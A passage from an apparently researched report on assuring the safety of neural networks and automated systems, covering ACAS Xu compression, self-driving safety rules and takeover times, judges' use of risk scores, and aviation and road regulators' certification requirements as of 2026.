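The HCAS networks were right at 99.65 per cent of grid points and the VCAS networks at 97.77 per cent, which leaves about 7,500 mistakes to store for HCAS and about 810,000 for VCAS. The networks and their lists of mistakes together take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that the full ACAS X tables need, which is about 860 times the HCAS total and 18 times the VCAS total.

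That comparison makes the safety nets look better than they should, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than the full tables. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Listing the correct advisory at every grid point, at one byte each, would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety nets are larger than the simplest alternative. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. They also warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a real system, which would have far more grid points. Their work shows that a safety net can correct every known mistake, but it does not yet show that one saves memory at full scale.

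#### Between the grid points

The guarantee applies only to the grid points. HCAS measures angles in steps of 9 degrees, which leaves gaps of about 6,300 feet at a distance of 40,000 feet. The system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that engineers have checked, but its advisory may suit a slightly different encounter from the real one.

An earlier version of the method covers the inputs between grid values. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues divided the range of inputs into boxes bounded by grid values. A verifier then computed which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. If the verifier could not show that all these advisories were consistent with the table, the box went into the safety net.

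This guarantee is stronger but covers a much smaller part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the time until they lose vertical separation, and still had 304,000 boxes to check.

### Doing without the network

Since the table is the standard of correctness, engineers could also compress it without introducing errors. Boniol and colleagues do this by writing each grid point as 30 binary digits and building binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether one digit is 1, and the answers show whether a particular advisory applies.

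Neighbouring encounters usually call for the same advisory. Many branches of the diagram are therefore identical, and the software keeps only one copy of each. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a better order cut the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638.

| | Size for one previous advisory | Average time on a desktop computer | Average time on small onboard computers |
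|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | Too large to load |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | 72 to 514 microseconds |
| Networks with a safety net | At least 65 MB | Not measured | Not measured |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 0.5 microseconds | 3 to 7 microseconds |

The average times are all far below the one second available, so the diagram's main advantages are its size and exactness. The diagram is smaller partly because it records only which advisory is best and leaves out the table's scores. Without those scores, the table would take up about 94 MB, still about 35 to 50 times the diagram's size.

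The missing scores matter when there are several intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them before choosing an advisory. The diagram can handle only one intruder, and adding the scores would make it much larger. Christensen and colleagues also trained their final networks to give only the best advisory, so their safety nets presumably have the same limitation.

An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the table. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten *Reluplex* properties against the exact logic, four failed for at least one previous advisory. One of these forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically, but the table breaks it when the previous advisory was a weak turn. It is unclear whether the table or the property is at fault, but a safety net would not catch the problem because it treats the table as correct.

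### Rules and brakes for cars

Nobody can list a driving network's mistakes in advance, so a car's safeguard has to recognise danger on the road. One approach is to set limits that the car must obey whatever its network recommends. The best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving technology. The RSS rule for following another car compares stopping distances, like the rule in Prebet and colleagues' highway study, but also allows for the car speeding up before it brakes. The gap must be at least:

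vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

As before, v and b are the car's own speed and the braking it can rely on, and u and B are the speed and hardest braking of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car might accelerate during that time.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 78 metres. If the designers assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum falls to 65 metres. The formula doesn't determine B, so the designers must choose between a longer gap, which other drivers are more likely to cut into, and a shorter one, which may be too small if the car ahead brakes harder than they assumed.

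Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rules of RSS are meant to guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that a car obeying them avoids collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for cars following one another in a lane. But the promise of zero accidents holds only if every car in traffic follows the rules, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out, and human drivers often will not.

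The rules also need accurate positions and speeds. The monitor that prevented every crash in Prebet and colleagues' highway simulation had these, but on a real road the car's perception software has to estimate them. If that software misses a pedestrian, a rule that relies on it will miss her too. An emergency brake with its own sensors, like the one Uber switched off in its Volvo, is a better safeguard against this kind of error.

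Separate brakes can also activate when they shouldn't. One Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described a car that braked from 80 to 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather, and stopped using the automation for about a month afterward. Interviews like this cannot show how often false braking happens, but they show that it can lead people to stop using a system.

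### How quickly people take over

Some self-driving cars ask a person to take over when the car reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on this handover and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 260 feet.

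Drivers' response times vary widely around the average. Mean times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. A car that allowed only the average time would therefore give many drivers too little time to respond. But drivers may dismiss very early requests as false alarms.

Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they start to steer or brake. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.20 seconds to regain control after reacting.

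Some people take over from a self-driving car before they know what is happening on the road. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* describes a simulator experiment in which between 17.9 and 25.6 per cent of participants took control before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither the person nor the car was monitoring it. The share was below 2.6 per cent when the system had first asked them to monitor the road. An early request to do so therefore seems well worth including.

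These drivers all received an alarm, but a car can give one only if it detects the problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two driver-assistance cars on a track, using bends and stationary obstacles modelled on real crashes. Neither car issued a takeover request in either scenario, though the cars gave other warnings in some runs. The tests used only two drivers and three runs per scenario, so they are weak evidence about other cars, but they show that a car can fail to request a takeover when one is needed.

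Without an alarm, the driver has to notice the problem. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the automation than when they drove manually. Uber's safety driver in Tempe looked up too late to help. A person with more time can still make a mistake, as Waymo's remote assistant in Austin did by giving the wrong answer about a school bus while the car was safely stationary.

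### What judges do with risk scores

A judge has far more time than a driver to catch an error, but can't tell whether a risk score is wrong just by looking at it. Studies of real courts show that judges often depart from the scores, though not necessarily because they have spotted an error.

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in decisions about release before trial. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which cites Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The increase was largest for defendants with low or moderate scores. By early 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits.

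#### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia. From July 2002, the state used a points-based checklist to score people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a box on the cover sheet recommended a lighter punishment, such as probation, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

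To see whether judges responded to the recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation probably explains any sudden difference in their sentences. To find the overall effect, they compared how sentences changed after 2002 for eligible defendants and for those the tool did not cover. They used the same method for a separate tool, introduced in 2001, that allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores.

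| Comparison | Chance of jail or prison | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent: just below the cutoff, compared with just above | 6 points lower | About 23% shorter |
| Nonviolent: overall effect of the tool | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nonviolent: effect on people under 23, relative to older people | 4 points higher | About 12% longer |
| The same effect in a simulation where judges always followed the tool | 15 points higher | 53% longer |
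| Convicted of rape: overall effect of the tool | 5 points lower | About 24% shorter |

The recommendations influenced judges, but longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Reoffending did not fall, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Judges followed recommendations for a lighter punishment only 44 per cent of the time.

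Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) seems to contradict this. It describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions that found much less jail time for low-risk offenders. Both results can be true if people with higher scores received more jail time. The Tulane study also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac saw no statewide change in racial disparities, but they could not rule out a moderate increase, and the gap widened among the judges who responded most to the tool.

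The score most clearly disadvantaged young people. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. Judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences anyway, following a long tradition of treating them as less to blame.

This protected many young people from the tool, but young people do reoffend more often, so the judges were pursuing a goal other than correcting wrong predictions. The share of recommendations that judges reject is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

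For people convicted of rape, the tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made judges more willing to be lenient, because they could point to it if the person offended again. If so, judges were using the score to protect themselves from criticism rather than checking whether it was right.

A score can also change how a judge sees the rest of the case. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* tested 340 judges, each randomly given one of four versions of the same case. Without risk information, the likelihood of prison was 45.8 per cent for the poorer defendant and 59.5 per cent for the richer one, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. The same risk information made prison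 more likely for the poorer defendant and less likely for the richer one.

Judges also have little to check a score against. When Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction model from the Virginia data, it explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended.

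## What aviation regulators require before a network may fly

In civil aviation, most of the checking happens before equipment enters service, so safety depends less on someone catching an error in use. To get a system approved by the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, a manufacturer has to show that the system does its job and creates no unacceptable hazard. Neither agency has finished working out how a manufacturer could show this for a neural network.

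### How the severity of a failure decides the evidence

Engineers first ask what would happen if each function on the aircraft failed or misbehaved. The worst effect sets the function's development assurance level, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines as the rigour with which engineers must develop it. Level A is the strictest and level E the loosest. For software, the standard DO-178C sets out what each level demands, including how much of the code the tests must exercise:

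| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Much smaller safety margins or a much busier crew | Every statement |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margins | No set amount |
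| E | None | Outside the standard |

At the stricter levels, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary.

Suppose a program must give an alert when another aircraft is within two miles and getting closer. At level A, three tests would be enough: one with an aircraft that is near and approaching, one with an aircraft that is near but moving away, and one with an aircraft that is approaching but still far off. Together they show that each condition can change the result on its own, and a pilot would recognise the situation in each test.

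Aviation depends on this discipline because testing alone cannot reveal very rare faults. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this through flight experience would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths.

### Why code coverage says so little about a network

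The program that runs an ACAS Xu network can be about a dozen lines long, because it repeats the same calculation for every neuron. Running it on a single encounter executes every line. One or two encounters are normally enough to make every decision in the code come out both true and false, because some ReLUs will be active and others inactive.

Those tests would reach the same full coverage if someone replaced all the weights and biases with random numbers. The requirements would still catch the random network, because it would fail any test of its advisories. In handwritten code, unusual behaviour generally needs its own lines, and a coverage tool can show which lines no test has reached. A network's unusual behaviour comes from the same few lines as everything else it does, so full coverage is no longer a sign that engineers have tested enough.

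A neural network's requirements also cannot be traced to its individual weights, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI.

#### ACAS X is not a precedent

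ACAS X has its own performance standards, DO-385 for ACAS Xa and DO-386 for ACAS Xu, but they cover the logic based on lookup tables. The designers calculated those tables by dynamic programming, although the FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning".

A table is easier to accept than a set of weights, even though both are long lists of numbers that a short program reads. Each entry in the table is the score for one advisory in one encounter, so a reviewer can check it without looking at the rest. This isn't possible with a single weight, which has no such meaning. A safety net might avoid this problem by tying the network's advisories to the table's.

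### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is called learning assurance. It involves gathering evidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the network generalises, that is, performs well on data it has not seen.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning assurance fits into ordinary development. Engineers usually draw the development process as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from small tests to a test of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle, which makes a W. The first dip covers preparing the data, training the network and checking what it learned, and the second covers installing the network on the aircraft's computer and checking it again.

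The report came from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that wanted approval for its own neural-network products and so had an interest in a process they could pass. But EASA could hardly have designed a workable process without engineers who had tried to build such a system.

#### One requirement from data to test

The project used the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft. Daedalean has developed such a system, PilotEye, which can detect a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, at two miles, according to Aerospace Testing International. Two light aircraft flying straight at each other at 120 knots each would close that distance in 26 seconds.

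Suppose the requirement is to detect a Cessna 172 by the time it is two miles away, in at least 95 per cent of encounters, in daylight and reasonable visibility. At that distance, the plane's 36-foot wingspan covers about a fifth of a degree, or 13 pixels on a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. The 95 per cent figure and the camera details are invented.

The engineers must then decide how much of the requirement the network must meet. Suppose ordinary tracking software reports an aircraft when the network has found it in at least three of five successive images. If the network finds it in 82 per cent of images, and its misses are independent, the system will detect it about 96 per cent of the time. But misses are rarely independent. A white aircraft in front of a snowy hillside may be invisible to the network in all five images, so the final test has to count encounters as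 well as images.

Engineers then derive requirements for the data from the operational design domain. The images must include every kind of background, light, visibility and direction of approach in which the system is meant to work. Three backgrounds, three kinds of light, two levels of visibility and four directions already make 72 combinations. People label the aircraft in each image, and others check the labels.

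The engineers also divide the data into one set for training, one for choosing between networks and one for the final test. They should keep all the images from one flight in the same set, because successive images are nearly identical, and a network tested on near-copies of its training images would look better than it is. Cima and colleagues also warn against trying several networks on the final test set, because the best score may be partly due to luck.

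After training, the engineers test the network. If it detects the aircraft in all 59 of 59 independent encounters, they can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the 95 per cent requirement. If it misses one, they need 93 encounters in total. Testing each of the 72 combinations separately would take at least 4,248 encounters. Pooling them would take far fewer, but a failure in one combination, such as low sun over snow, might not show in the average.

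Those encounters are rare. Hughes reports that Daedalean had recorded around 500 hours of flight video, and light aircraft do not often pass within two miles of one another. Engineers can stage encounters or paste artificial aircraft into real images, but they must then show that the artificial aircraft are realistic enough.

The engineers then install the network on the aircraft's computer, often after simplifying it to run fast enough, which can change its answers. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the network keep its proven performance after this step, so the engineers check its accuracy again, along with its running time and memory use. A separate review confirms that they used the data properly throughout.

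They also need evidence of robustness, meaning that small disturbances such as dirt on the lens do not upset the result. Tests with altered images can supply some of this evidence, and formal verification can cover small changes to a particular image. For conditions outside the training data, Cima and colleagues discuss a monitor that checks during flight whether the camera's images still resemble the development data.

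Applicants continue to gather evidence after approval. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests asking them how they will monitor the system in service for declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour. This is difficult for a traffic detector, because nobody records a miss if neither the system nor the pilot notices the other aircraft. Comparing the detections with the positions that many aircraft broadcast would reveal some misses, but it would not reveal missed gliders, birds and other traffic that broadcasts nothing, and detecting that traffic is the main reason to have a camera.

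Learning assurance is a serious attempt to replace what code coverage used to provide, and its checks on data should catch many ordinary mistakes. But its evidence about performance is still statistical. Fifty-nine encounters without a miss can support a claim of 95 per cent reliability. Supporting a claim of 99.9 per cent takes almost 3,000, and testing cannot practically support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The method is therefore far more convincing for a system that assists a pilot than for one that flies the aircraft.

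### European rules still in draft

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and can act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how severe a failure would be.

The main guidance is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024 and covers level 1 and 2 applications. EASA can refer to the paper when setting conditions for a particular project, but describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval.

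Binding rules are further off. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal sets out detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that EASA intends to apply across aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

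On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

#### The missing industry standard

Regulators usually leave technical detail to industry standards, which they can then accept as a way of complying with their rules. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are jointly writing the standard for machine learning, so it has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Their joint committee dates from 2019.

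SAE and EUROCAE have not yet published their joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, the committee's slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

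The delay matters beyond the committee because EASA's proposed rules refer to the draft. Still, a late standard would be better than one that engineers could not apply consistently. The annual report also mentions extensive comments from industry, so the draft may be late because the committee is taking them seriously.

The first version will cover only networks that learn from examples with known answers and stay fixed afterwards. The ACAS Xu networks would qualify because they learned from the answers in a table, but a collision avoidance network that learned by trial and error in a simulator would not. EUROCAE plans a separate report on trial-and-error learning for mid-2027.

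### The FAA's line between learned and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap contains principles and plans, not requirements for manufacturers. Its most useful idea is the distinction between learned AI, which does not change in use, and learning AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA wants separate methods for the two.

The reason is that test results apply only to the version of the network that was tested. If the network in the Cessna example adjusted its weights after every flight, the results would no longer apply, and two aircraft that left the factory with identical systems might soon behave differently. Designers can still update a fixed network, but they decide when and can test the new version first. A planned update can still introduce a fault, as Waymo's software release did with school buses.

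The FAA also wants to begin with applications where a failure would do less harm and to learn from them before allowing riskier ones. It treats AI as a tool, for which the designer is responsible, and rules out calling it a copilot. It addresses fairness where it affects safety. For example, the designer of a system that monitors pilots' health must show that it works for pilots of every ethnicity.

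Until there is an accepted method, each applicant has to develop its own and get the FAA to agree to it. The FAA recognises that this approach is flexible, but also that the uncertainty discourages companies from bringing products to market.

A later FAA-linked research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the network and a simpler backup takes over if necessary, much like the monitor in Prebet and colleagues' highway study. The report came out in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024, so it does not assess EASA's later proposals.

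### PilotEye as the test case

PilotEye uses three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side, and a neural network that detects aircraft, drones and birds. Daedalean supplies the network and partnered with the American avionics company Avidyne. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval to install the system in existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing it at the same time, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*.

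PilotEye is a fairly undemanding test case. It only points out traffic, which makes it a level 1 system in EASA's scheme, and the companies want approval at assurance level C. At that level, DO-178C requires tests that run every statement in the code. Processing a single photograph would probably do that for the network's part. A pilot who gets no warning is no worse off than one without the system, unless having it makes them look outside less. EASA warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

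Even so, the approval has slipped repeatedly. In 2022, Avidyne hoped to have it the following year. Daedalean's roadmap also listed approval for 2023, followed in 2024 by a version that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, later reported that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By June 2025, the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), a promotional article.

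The most recent detailed account is AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, from October 2025. PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to begin that summer. In the FAA's usual sequence, the first two audits examine the plans and the development work, the third examines the testing, and the fourth is a final review. The regulators had therefore accepted how Daedalean meant to develop the network, but had not finished judging the evidence that it works.

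It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to the neural network. Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project, and that the two agencies were following each other's progress to reach compatible conclusions. New avionics also often run late for more routine reasons.

In January 2026, the defence manufacturer Destinus (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It promised to continue the civilian work, but most of the applications it listed were military, and Daedalean's chief executive became its head of military programmes. Destinus calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in the press release but doesn't name a certificate, so the release is poor evidence that PilotEye has one.

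AOPA wrote in October 2025 that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. EASA mentioned no later approval in its September 2026 account of its AI work, and wrote that the industry was still exploring AI that assists aircrew.

Whether a network can be certified is a narrower question than whether it can fly. Neural networks have flown on test aircraft for years, and in 2025 Daedalean's system guided a Bell OH-58 helicopter without GPS. Avidyne has pointed out that networks already analyse engine data. In these uses, either a test crew is ready to take over or a wrong answer does not immediately endanger the aircraft.

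## What road regulators require of driverless cars

Aircraft manufacturers have to convince a regulator that a new system is safe before it carries passengers, and European carmakers face a similar requirement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal official tests how well a driverless car drives before it enters service on public roads, so the federal government regulates mainly afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

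### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers must certify that a vehicle meets these standards before they sell it, and NHTSA can later check whether it does, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. None of the standards tests driving skill, because their writers assumed that a person would be driving.

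According to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026), a fully autonomous vehicle doesn't need approval from NHTSA if it has a steering wheel, brake pedal, mirrors and the other features of a human-driven car. Waymo's taxis have these controls, though nobody uses them on a driverless trip.

NHTSA gets much of its information from its Standing General Order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was on during the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) lists deaths, trips to hospital and airbag deployments among the criteria. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist also counts.

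The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and eased some of the reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a crash just because a car with driver assistance needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports criticised for leaving regulators with less data. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years.

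NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may point to a defect. But only a crash triggers a report, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in the data. NHTSA has to learn about such cases from the police, schools or journalists, or by asking the company.

NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect, demand records and order a recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk. Companies usually recall the vehicles before NHTSA orders them to. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and smoke. Soon afterwards, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their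 software might not detect heavy smoke. The vehicles had already been carrying the public for months.

### Cars without pedals

A manufacturer that wants to leave out human controls can ask NHTSA to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year from the relevant standards. Zoox applied in August 2025 for its robotaxi, which has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. In July 2026, it received the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi service, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

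The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and glass, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA concluded that the vehicle was as safe as one that complied with them. The head of NHTSA said the agency still wanted to make sure that the automated driving system would "operate appropriately", according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

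NHTSA therefore made the exemption conditional on Zoox reporting crashes and inappropriate stops, publishing maps of where it operates and keeping its remote operators in the United States. Zoox also cannot sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can change the conditions as it learns how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. As a result, Zoox faces closer federal supervision of its driving than Waymo does, although the legal reason is that its vehicles lack manual controls.

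Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 without an exemption. NHTSA opened a query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

The brake standard looks like Tesla's biggest problem. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) quotes the standard's requirement that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no such control. Another standard requires turn signals to cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA proposed dropping the foot-control rule for automated vehicles in June 2026, but the existing rule applies until the agency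 finishes the rulemaking.

A week after opening the query, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath, including whether the company had temporarily fitted a steering wheel and pedals to certify the car and then removed them. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to answer properly at $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. If Tesla answered none of the questions and each counted as one violation, it would reach the maximum in about eight months.

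Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. At that point, NHTSA had not found that the car broke any standard. Unless NHTSA finds a violation, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, while Zoox is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The decision will reveal little about safety in traffic, because a Cybercab with a brake pedal could comply with the standard and still drive past a stopped school bus.

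NHTSA has begun work on standards for how driverless cars drive. It is spending $5 million on a three-year project to gather the data, and its head expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

### California's permits

States can add their own requirements, and California's are among the strictest. Its DMV requires a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

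Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to expose a system that often makes mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about the risk of injury. At the injury-crash rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, an ordinary driver would have an 83 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A system with twice that rate would still have a 69 per cent chance.

The safety case may be more informative. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), it must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. NHTSA has for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

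The DMV must be satisfied that a system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury before allowing a commercial service. Because the rules do not define the term, the DMV can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but a company cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and two companies with similar evidence might get different decisions.

The 2026 rules also changed what happens after approval:

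- Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.
- Companies must report mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, as well as collisions.
- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message.
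- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

The notices and the wider reporting could reveal some of the dangerous behaviour that crash reports miss. Restricting where a company operates also gives the DMV an option between doing nothing and shutting down a service. In November, for example, it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company keep running its city service.

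### Safety-case bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a safety case. The leading proposal for cars is U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill introduced in February. It would require manufacturers to give arguments and evidence that their system does not present an unreasonable risk. They would also have to explain how the system detects and responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys state traffic law and recognises the limits of its operational design domain.

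The bill would require a safety case for each version of the driving system, but manufacturers would certify their own, and NHTSA would see one only if it asked. An earlier draft would also have stopped states from regulating vehicles that had a safety case on file, Smart Cities Dive reported in January. A law like that could replace California's review with the manufacturer's own certification.

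The bill and its companion legislation would together raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). The bill passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, but the full committee had not agreed on it by June. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require manufacturers to define an operational design domain and forbid them to operate outside it.

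A separate highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of driverless trucks to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers. A House committee approved it by 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The full House never voted on it, and Congress will probably extend the existing highway law instead, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of either proposal would have to reintroduce it.

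### Approval before sale in Europe

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles built to it, a process called type approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, in force since 15 September 2022, sets out the rules for fully automated vehicles.

The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the company's procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and handling problems in service. It also reviews the car's design and the supporting evidence. The file includes the operational design domain, what the car does when it cannot continue, software updates and data recording (kvynlim, 2026, *EU ADS Type Approval*).

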